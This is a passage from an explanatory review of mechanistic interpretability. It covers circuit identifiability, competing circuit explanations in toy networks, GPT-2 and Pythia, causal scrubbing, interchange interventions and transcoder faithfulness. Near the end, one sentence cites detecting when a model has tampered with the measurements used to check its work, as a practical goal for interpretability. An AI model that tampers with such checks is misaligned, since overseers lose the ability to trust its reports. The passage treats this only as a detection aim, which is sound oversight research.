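An experimenter can distinguish the circuits by setting one component to a fixed value and comparing the network's output with the output predicted from each circuit. Fixing a component outside a circuit doesn't change the prediction from that circuit.

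| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Setting A to 1 when X is 0 rules out {B}, which wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. The position paper uses these interventions, which amount to patching in a value from a run where X is 1. Setting each component to 0 also works, and is a version of the completeness test that Wang and colleagues proposed. These tests leave only {A, B}, which the preference for small circuits had eliminated.

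*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this kind of example to define identifiability. A researcher first has to choose a set of questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

where the average runs over the questions $q$. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of the class has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has declared harmless. A faithfulness score asks only one question, which is what the network outputs on ordinary inputs. If some explanation answers every question exactly, then adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that do so. In a language model, though, redundant routes may operate only in some contexts, so researchers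 don't know in advance which interventions would separate them.

### Counting explanations of XOR

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, so that they could count how many explanations pass the usual tests. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways that differ in their intermediate steps, such as "(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)" or "(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)".

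In one of their two searches, the researchers located circuits first and then interpreted them. They ran every sub-network with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations and with the gates already assigned to earlier neurons. The average circuit had about 536 such interpretations.

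A neuron can fit several logic gates because its activation is a number, and the researcher has to decide which values count as "on". If the activation is the sum of two binary inputs, it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they patched in the neurons' values from another input, made the equivalent change in the formula, and checked that the network and the formula gave the same output. They found 159 matches that passed every time, including some for each formula.

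Méloux and colleagues then trained networks on various logic gates, with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers widened, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with locations, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and a location. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

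These totals partly reflect how the researchers counted. A circuit with one superfluous neuron added counts as a new circuit, and two circuits can both be sufficient without contradicting each other. The two different formulas that matched the network are a bigger problem, because both passed a causal test that is stricter than a faithfulness score. A researcher who had tried only one of them would have had good reason to report it as the network's algorithm.

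Results from these networks are hard to extrapolate to language models. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models perform far more tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations, but they are also vastly larger, which may increase it. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to explain why.

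### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small

*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, published in May 2026, set out to find different circuits for the same task in a language model. The researchers used a mask-learning search with zero ablation. After finding one circuit $R$, they ran the search again with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all connections, $l_e$ is the number that the search adjusts for connection $e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 when the search is likely to keep that connection. The penalty therefore grows with each connection that the second search reuses from the first circuit.

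On IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that share only 96. The researchers measure overlap by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits, which gives 4.1%. They describe this as close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 1.9%. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

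The study calls a circuit faithful within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if its accuracy is no more than $\varepsilon$ below the full model's:

$$\text{accuracy}(C) \geq \text{accuracy}(M) - \varepsilon$$

On IOI, accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right name is more probable than the wrong one, so a circuit could pass this test while giving almost no probability to either name. The researchers kept only prompts that the full model gets right, and both circuits scored 100%, so they pass with a tolerance of zero. In a series of 20 circuits found with the penalty, the worst scored 98.8% and would need a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points to pass. On the other eight tasks, the paired circuits scored between 91.3% and 100%.

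The overlap between circuits depends heavily on how researchers search for them. These are the study's other IOI results, with the chance figure for comparison:

| How the two circuits were obtained | Overlap |
|---|---|
| At random, with the sizes above (calculated) | 1.9% |
| Search with the overlap penalty | 4.1% |
| Edge Pruning, optimised for the right answer | 6.4% (lowest pair) |
| Search without the penalty, from different random starts | 18.5% |
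| Edge Pruning, optimised to match the model's whole output | 34.0% (lowest pair) |

Edge Pruning found much more similar circuits when it had to match all of the model's probabilities. The researchers suggest that this objective keeps connections that have little to do with the task. The greater similarity is also consistent with the definition of identifiability, since fewer circuits pass a stricter test.

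The study includes a theorem about why such circuits should exist. If each connection contributes a roughly fixed amount to the logits, a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' contributions. There are so many possible circuits that some pairs with few connections in common must have nearly equal sums. This shows that the two circuits in such a pair resemble each other, but the theorem assumes, without proving, that they also resemble the full model.

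### Whether both circuits are at work

One result in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* casts doubt on its conclusion that several mechanisms for IOI are present and active when GPT-2 small runs normally. The second circuit gets every prompt right by itself. But when the researchers removed the first circuit's connections from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained.

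In the two-path network, removing A leaves the output correct because B takes over. The second IOI circuit didn't take over when the first was removed. It may depend on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it may work only when the rest of the model is inactive. In the second case, it could be partly a product of the search, like the circuits Drori found for a nonsense task. Removing only the first circuit's unshared connections would help distinguish these possibilities.

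The smallest circuit in the study also shows how little the accuracy test requires. It has three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of one attention head, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, it gives the right name the higher probability on 86.7% of prompts.

Wang and colleagues classed this head as one of two negative name movers, which lower the scores of names they attend to. Its query and key receive nothing from the prompt, so it presumably attends to every word equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score more than Mary's. If the circuit works this way, it passes the test by making both names less likely.

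The researchers argue that even these three connections aren't essential. When they barred the search from using them, it found no circuit for the full IOI task with an accuracy above 80%. It found good circuits when they ran it separately on prompts that name the subject first and prompts that name the indirect object first. But within each set, the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could get every prompt right by choosing whichever name is there. Wang and colleagues blocked this shortcut by using both orders.

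### Interchangeable circuits in Pythia

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published in June 2026, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. It tests whether models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five words again. The model has to predict the target word.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

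The circuits differed a great deal, especially in larger models. In the largest model, two circuits overlapped by an average of 38.5% if they came from the same frequency band and 36.6% if they came from different bands. So most of the variation came from repeating the search on a new sample of words, and little came from word frequency.

These structural differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added those found in only one band. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, so they weren't specialised for the band where they were found. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the connections common to all five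 lacked.

The researchers also found much of a known copying mechanism in that core. In this mechanism, previous-token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head had connections in the common core.

Some circuits transferred in only one direction. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, while circuits found on more common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits found on rarer words kept more connections.

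The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism if the swap comes late in the model, where the stream may already contain the answer, because two different mechanisms could write their answers in the same form.

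A null result like this could also mean that the tests miss real differences. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference. The researchers limit their conclusion to connections between whole components. They didn't test whether rare and common words use different token positions, or different features within a component.

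### What divides the two readings

The two studies share an author, Jingcheng Niu, and both conclude that a single run of a search doesn't find "the" circuit for a task. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats the different circuits as competing mechanisms within one model, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats them as different samples of connections from one computation.

The two studies disagree partly because their experiments differed. The first penalised overlap between circuits, used zero ablation and mostly checked which of two words a circuit preferred. The second compared ordinary runs of a search that had to match the model's whole output, used activations from altered prompts, and counted an answer as right only if it ranked above every other word. Its circuits therefore had less room to differ. It also studied copying, which may depend more on a single mechanism than IOI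 does.

Both studies found many mechanisms if a mechanism is a set of connections. But if a mechanism is a computation, neither low overlap nor equal accuracy shows whether the circuits perform the same one.

Results also depend on whether a circuit is defined by its connections or its components. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of the common core rose by 85 percentage points when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of its components instead of only the selected ones. The two low-overlap IOI circuits share 64% of their combined components, but random selections of the same sizes would share about 54%, because each circuit contains about 70% of the model's components. The overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the circuits share a mechanism with different wiring.

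Researchers could get more direct evidence by looking inside the low-overlap IOI circuits. If both circuits produce a signal that marks the repeated name, and swapping that signal between them doesn't change their answers, they probably do the same computation through different connections. If one marks the repeated name and the other counts words, they should give different answers on prompts designed to distinguish those methods. Researchers would also have to show that the full model uses each signal.

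Running the search with the overlap penalty on the Pythia copying task would test the single-mechanism reading. If the search still found accurate circuits that lacked most of the shared core, the case for a single mechanism would be weaker.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers hold that a network runs a particular algorithm and that interpretability aims to find it. On this view, the work isn't finished while several incompatible explanations remain. Conflicting explanations also make it hard for people to feel they understand something, which Méloux and colleagues give as a psychological reason for wanting only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that finding a true algorithm requires evidence that singles one out, but it doesn't reject the search.

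A researcher who takes this view should treat a reported circuit as a candidate. Its faithfulness score shows that it is sufficient under the chosen ablation, but calling it the mechanism requires experiments that it passes and the other candidates fail. Choosing the simplest candidate can help, but it can't distinguish {A} from {B}, and in the two-path network it rejects the correct circuit. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node justifies dismissing a completely different explanation.

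Others take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model, so several explanations can coexist. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same motion in different terms. The comparison is imperfect because those formulations make identical predictions, so no experiment distinguishes them. An experimenter can set any activation in a neural network, and {A} and {B} then make different predictions.

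For a pragmatist, then, a reported circuit needs a stated purpose. The circuit {A} is good enough for predicting the two-path network's output on ordinary inputs, but not for switching the behaviour off, because removing A leaves B in place and the output doesn't change. Someone who wants to control the behaviour may therefore need to know about the other routes, even if they don't care which explanation is true.

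*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees with the pragmatists about goals but not about standards of evidence. It argues that a network has no single correct explanation, but that once researchers have fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, there is a fact about which explanation is best. It recommends running the same search on networks with randomised weights, to check that the method doesn't find equally good circuits where there is nothing to find. If several explanations still fit, researchers should report all of them. For the two-path network with no interventions, they should report that either path suffices.

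Researchers can't feasibly list every circuit in a language model, so they need a way to combine the results of repeated searches. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. This filters out connections that appear only by chance in sampling, but it can also discard a real alternative. If three searches of the two-path network returned {A}, {A} and {B}, this rule would keep only A. Keeping everything that any run found would correctly include both A and B, but in GPT-2 small the 20 IOI circuits found with the overlap penalty together contain 7,382 connections, nearly a quarter of the model's connections.

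## Tests of the algorithm itself

A circuit's faithfulness score doesn't depend on what researchers think its components compute, so they can't use it to distinguish between two algorithms that give the same answers. To test an algorithm, researchers have to write it down as a series of steps, match each step to a part of the network, and predict what should happen when they swap activations at that step.

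### Swaps that should change nothing

Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022. If two prompts give a step of the hypothesized algorithm the same value, swapping activations between them at that step shouldn't affect the model's performance. In one run, causal scrubbing makes every kind of swap that the hypothesis allows and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

For IOI, suppose the hypothesis is that the duplicate-token heads detect whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, the S-inhibition heads pass this on, and the name movers copy the other name. The experimenter runs the model on the prompt about Mary and John with these replacements:

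- The S-inhibition heads' output comes from a random prompt where the repeated name also came second, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the garden, Bob gave a bone to".
- While the S-inhibition heads compute that output, the duplicate-token heads' signal comes from yet another prompt with the repeated name in second place.
- Everything outside the hypothesis takes its value from a random prompt.

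The name movers still read the candidate names from prompts with Mary first and John second. If the hypothesis is right, Mary's mean lead over John should stay at about 3.56 in GPT-2 small. A large fall would be evidence against the hypothesis, but it wouldn't show whether the heads carry something besides position or whether the hypothesis omits a connection.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no closing bracket comes too early. Scores were scaled so that 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. Specifying how the pair of heads gets its information scored 88%, specifying this for only the third head scored 84%, and specifying both scored 72%. The hypothesis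 was therefore roughly right but incomplete.

They also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. It recovered only 35% of performance on text where copying from earlier context tends to help. A revised account, which let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and allowed information to flow along some extra paths, recovered 86%.

Part of such a gain can come from making the hypothesis less specific. The experimenter no longer scrambles a path once the hypothesis includes it, so a hypothesis that included every path would score 100% while explaining nothing. A score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how specific the hypothesis was.

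### What scrubbing can miss

An incomplete hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing. Redwood Research gives the example of the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's score in IOI. If a hypothesis omits them, scrubbing replaces their output with values from random prompts, which may weaken this effect. If that raises Mary's lead by 0.5 and scrubbing another omitted component lowers it by 0.5, the two omissions cancel and the hypothesis seems complete. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the result most, which would expose both omissions.

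Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. On the original IOI templates, discounting repeated names and avoiding the subject of the last clause always pick the same name, so they allow the same swaps and get the same score.

The test may be too strict in other respects. It allows a swap only if the two inputs have exactly the same value at that step. If a head represents a quantity such as nesting depth as a fraction, inputs with nearly equal fractions can't be swapped, even though researchers would accept an explanation that is only approximately right. Redwood Research calls this an inconsistency in its approach. A hypothesis may also be so specific that no other prompt shares the required property, which leaves nothing to swap in.

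One commenter worried that the method sets too high a bar for calling something a circuit. Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, thinks that explanations score badly because they are unimpressive, and describes the team's own results on IOI as mediocre. But in a comment a few months after publication, one of the researchers admitted not knowing what the percentages mean. A score of 50% might mean that an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but lacks several minor factors.

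### Swaps that should change the answer

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter sets a variable in the proposed algorithm to its value on another prompt, makes the matching swap in the network, and checks whether the two give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues did this with their formulas for XOR. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = P\big(N(x,\ h_V \leftarrow h_V(x')) = A(x,\ V \leftarrow V(x'))\big)$$

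Here $N$ is the network's answer, $A$ is the algorithm's answer, $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is the other prompt, and $h_V$ is the part of the network that supposedly represents the variable $V$.

Suppose again that $V$ is the place of the repeated name. It is "second" for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "first" for "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Setting $V$ to "first" on the Mary and John prompt makes the algorithm exclude Mary, so the network should answer "John" after the swap. If it still answers "Mary", the swapped part doesn't control the choice. If it answers "Bob", the swapped part probably carried the answer itself.

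Wang and colleagues' swaps of the S-inhibition heads can serve as a test of this kind, although they didn't frame them that way. The table sets their results beside what two hypotheses predict for the original prompt:

| Prompt that supplied the heads' outputs | Prediction if they carry the name to avoid | Prediction if they carry its place | Mean lead of Mary over John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Mary | Mary | 3.55 |
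| John and Mary … Mary | John | Mary | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | John | −0.99 |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | John | −3.16 |

The two middle rows contradict the hypothesis that the heads carry only the name. The hypothesis that they carry only the place correctly predicts the preferred name in every row, on average, but does not explain the sizes of the averages. A sum in which the place contributes about 2.4, the name about 1.0 and everything else about 0.3 fits all four averages to within roughly 0.1.

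Interchange accuracy could miss the name's contribution, because it measures only which answer scores higher. Causal scrubbing would probably detect it. If a signal about an unrelated name such as "Bob" favours neither Mary nor John, replacing the heads' output with it would reduce the lead from 3.55 to about 2.7.

When interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching effects throughout, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger (2025) uses this idea as a common language for many methods, including activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis. Causal scrubbing compares the network's performance before and after swaps that shouldn't matter, while an interchange intervention also tests predictions about how the answer should change.

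### Maps that fit any algorithm

To run an interchange intervention, researchers need to know which part of the network represents the variable. Originally, they had to guess. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that a wrong guess can cause them to miss structure that exists. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the dispute over misleading directions, learns the location instead. It trains a map $\phi$ that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$.

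The usual map is linear, in effect a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
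3. At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets the map work like a lookup table. The map can identify both prompts from their activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and use the third condition to find an activation that produces that answer. None of these steps uses the network's own way of solving the task.

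Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps on real networks. For IOI, they used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and tested a single variable, the order of the names, which is equivalent to the position of the repeated name. Only the two largest models had learned the task in training. Yet the maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained, randomly initialized models of every size.

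An untrained network can't do IOI, so the map must have supplied the missing computation. Without a swap, $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ cancel and the network performs as poorly as usual. Reporting ordinary accuracy alongside interchange accuracy would therefore expose this failure, but it wouldn't detect a flexible map that matched a capable model to an algorithm the model doesn't use.

The theorem shows only that a map exists, not that training would find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting. However, they tested their trained maps by measuring interchange accuracy on held-out prompts, so those maps did more than memorise particular examples. On a simpler task, where a small network judges whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, accuracy for one of three proposed algorithms stayed near 50% with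 every map, even the most flexible. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still not being powerful enough.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the failure on untrained networks. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose along with the model's ability to do IOI. But this pattern mainly shows that the model has to be able to do the task for a linear map to work well. A stronger check would be to fit linear maps for rival algorithms to the same trained model and see whether only one succeeds.

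Sutter and colleagues don't think that restricting the map to be linear fully solves the problem, because there is evidence that models represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss these. Similar disputes arose over probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations, because a powerful probe may learn to compute the information itself. Proposed remedies included measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but researchers never settled on one.

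### Random circuits as a baseline

An untrained network provides a baseline for a map. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) earlier used random circuits as a baseline for published ones. Their tests require only a list of a circuit's connections, so they can show whether the circuit is a good candidate but not whether its proposed algorithm is right.

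They began with three strict tests, each of which assumes that the circuit is ideal and looks for evidence against it:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the model outscores it. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins on 40% to 60% of prompts.
- Independence: after an experimenter removes the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
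- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant connections, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

They applied these tests to two small transformers compiled from written programs, whose circuits they therefore knew, and to four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained models:

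| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

A pass means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, and the researchers didn't measure how often a flawed circuit would pass. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half the prompts and 5 below it on the rest passes. The minimality failures are easier to interpret, since the researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

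Their more flexible tests reverse the burden of proof, because the null hypothesis is that the published circuit beats no more than 90% of random circuits. A circuit passes only if there is evidence that it beats more than that. The IOI and greater-than circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of them.

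Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. But damage was a poor measure of how much of the mechanism had been removed. Removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when activations were replaced with ones from counterfactual prompts, but not when they were set to zero.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. For IOI, this supports the claim that the circuit contains important connections, but it does not test the three-step algorithm.

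### The same output from a different mechanism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that also reproduces its intermediate activations, and takes the latter as the aim of the field. Matching the network step by step in this way seems like a good way to rule out a false algorithm, although the network can still use a different mechanism within each step.

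*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example with transcoders. A transcoder is a simplified replacement for one layer of a network. It learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input while keeping as few units active as possible, which makes the layer easier to interpret.

In Olah's example, the layer takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It does this with two units per number, using the function ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero:

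$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random lists finds this solution. Olah then made one particular list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. With 5% repeats, the transcoder learned an extra unit that recognises $p$ and outputs the whole of it at once. A unit of this kind might add

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

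On $p$, the sum is 3, so the unit outputs exactly $p$. The faithful solution needs three active units to produce the same output, so the penalty on active units favours the shortcut. The original layer does not treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder produces the correct output through a different computation from the layer's.

When the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the real layer outputs (1.1, 1, 1). But if only the shortcut unit is active, the transcoder outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because it treats the three numbers as one object.

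Olah's remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. Near $p$, the real layer's Jacobian has 1 on the diagonal for the first three numbers and 0 elsewhere, while the shortcut's has 1 in all nine places. Adding a penalty for the mismatch,

$$\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|^2,$$

removed the memorised unit, although some of the remaining units still differed from the layer's own.

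This is a preliminary note about a toy model, and Olah asks readers to treat it like an informal lab talk. A transcoder might lower the new penalty without becoming more faithful to the layer's computation, by using units with large weights that are barely active. Matching the Jacobian exactly may not even be desirable in a real model, where neurons often help represent several features at once. But the example shows that matching a layer's output on ordinary data, however closely, doesn't establish how the layer computes it.

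### Stating the assumptions

Each of these tests supports a claim about an algorithm only if certain assumptions hold, such as that the map is simple enough or that the hypothesis omits nothing important. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers should state these assumptions, as economists do when they make causal claims.

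A review of ten papers, including the original IOI study, found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three did so partly. The other two, which kept validation scores separate from causal claims, were mainly critiques of existing methods.

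Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. They found no section dedicated to assumptions in any of them, and found validation scores used in place of assumptions in 19 to 26, depending on how they resolved disagreements. This larger audit is weak evidence about the full papers because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which can't show that the main text lacks a section on assumptions. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure.

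Lin and Liu would want the IOI study to state at least three assumptions: the circuit includes every route to the answer, patching doesn't activate parallel routes, and the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. They would also want a test of each assumption, or a statement of what would count against it. Their account is somewhat unfair to Wang and colleagues, whose completeness test addresses the first assumption and whose work on backup heads is relevant to the second. Wang and colleagues gave less attention to the third, and later results on top-answer accuracy suggest that it matters.

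Joshi and colleagues provide a list of common gaps between what a paper implies and what its evidence supports. These are the ones most relevant to circuits:

| What a paper may imply | What the evidence usually supports |
|---|---|
| This is the circuit for the behaviour | This circuit's output fits the behaviour, and other circuits' might too |
| The behaviour requires this component | Intervening on this component can produce the behaviour, and other routes may exist |
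| The mechanism works on other kinds of prompt | The effect holds on the prompts in the experiment |
| The model computes with this concept | A probe can read the concept from the activations |
| A low loss means that the search found the true circuit | The search found one of several solutions that fit |

They also hold that a claim of necessity is about whether the model's answer to a particular prompt would have been different without the component. In medicine this kind of claim is hard to test, because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. A language model is easier to study, since an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one component changed. The result still depends on what replaces the component and what the experimenter holds fixed, and Lin and Liu want papers to state assumptions of this kind.

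Disclosure won't settle every disagreement about mechanisms. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison of the results. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results after publication. Lin and Liu acknowledge a more basic risk, that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate.

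### The pragmatic alternative

Some researchers think trying to prove explanations faithful is misplaced effort. Shlegeris now doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy ones, and wishes his team had never tried. He would judge work on model internals by whether it helps with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work. Joshi and colleagues attribute a similar position to Nanda and others, who recommended in 2025 that researchers choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal.

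Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. A tool may pass by relying on something peculiar to the test data, and then fail elsewhere. They cite the example of probes built on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features. These probes failed when the kind of data changed. Joshi and colleagues argue that to know when a tool will keep working, researchers need evidence that rules out explanations of its success under which it would fail elsewhere.

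But the reply doesn't show that researchers need the full algorithm. Someone who wants to detect tampering could test a detector on many kinds of data without knowing every step behind it. Another advantage of the pragmatic approach is that a tool can clearly fail. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools therefore added nothing useful for this task, though the result doesn't show whether their readings were true.
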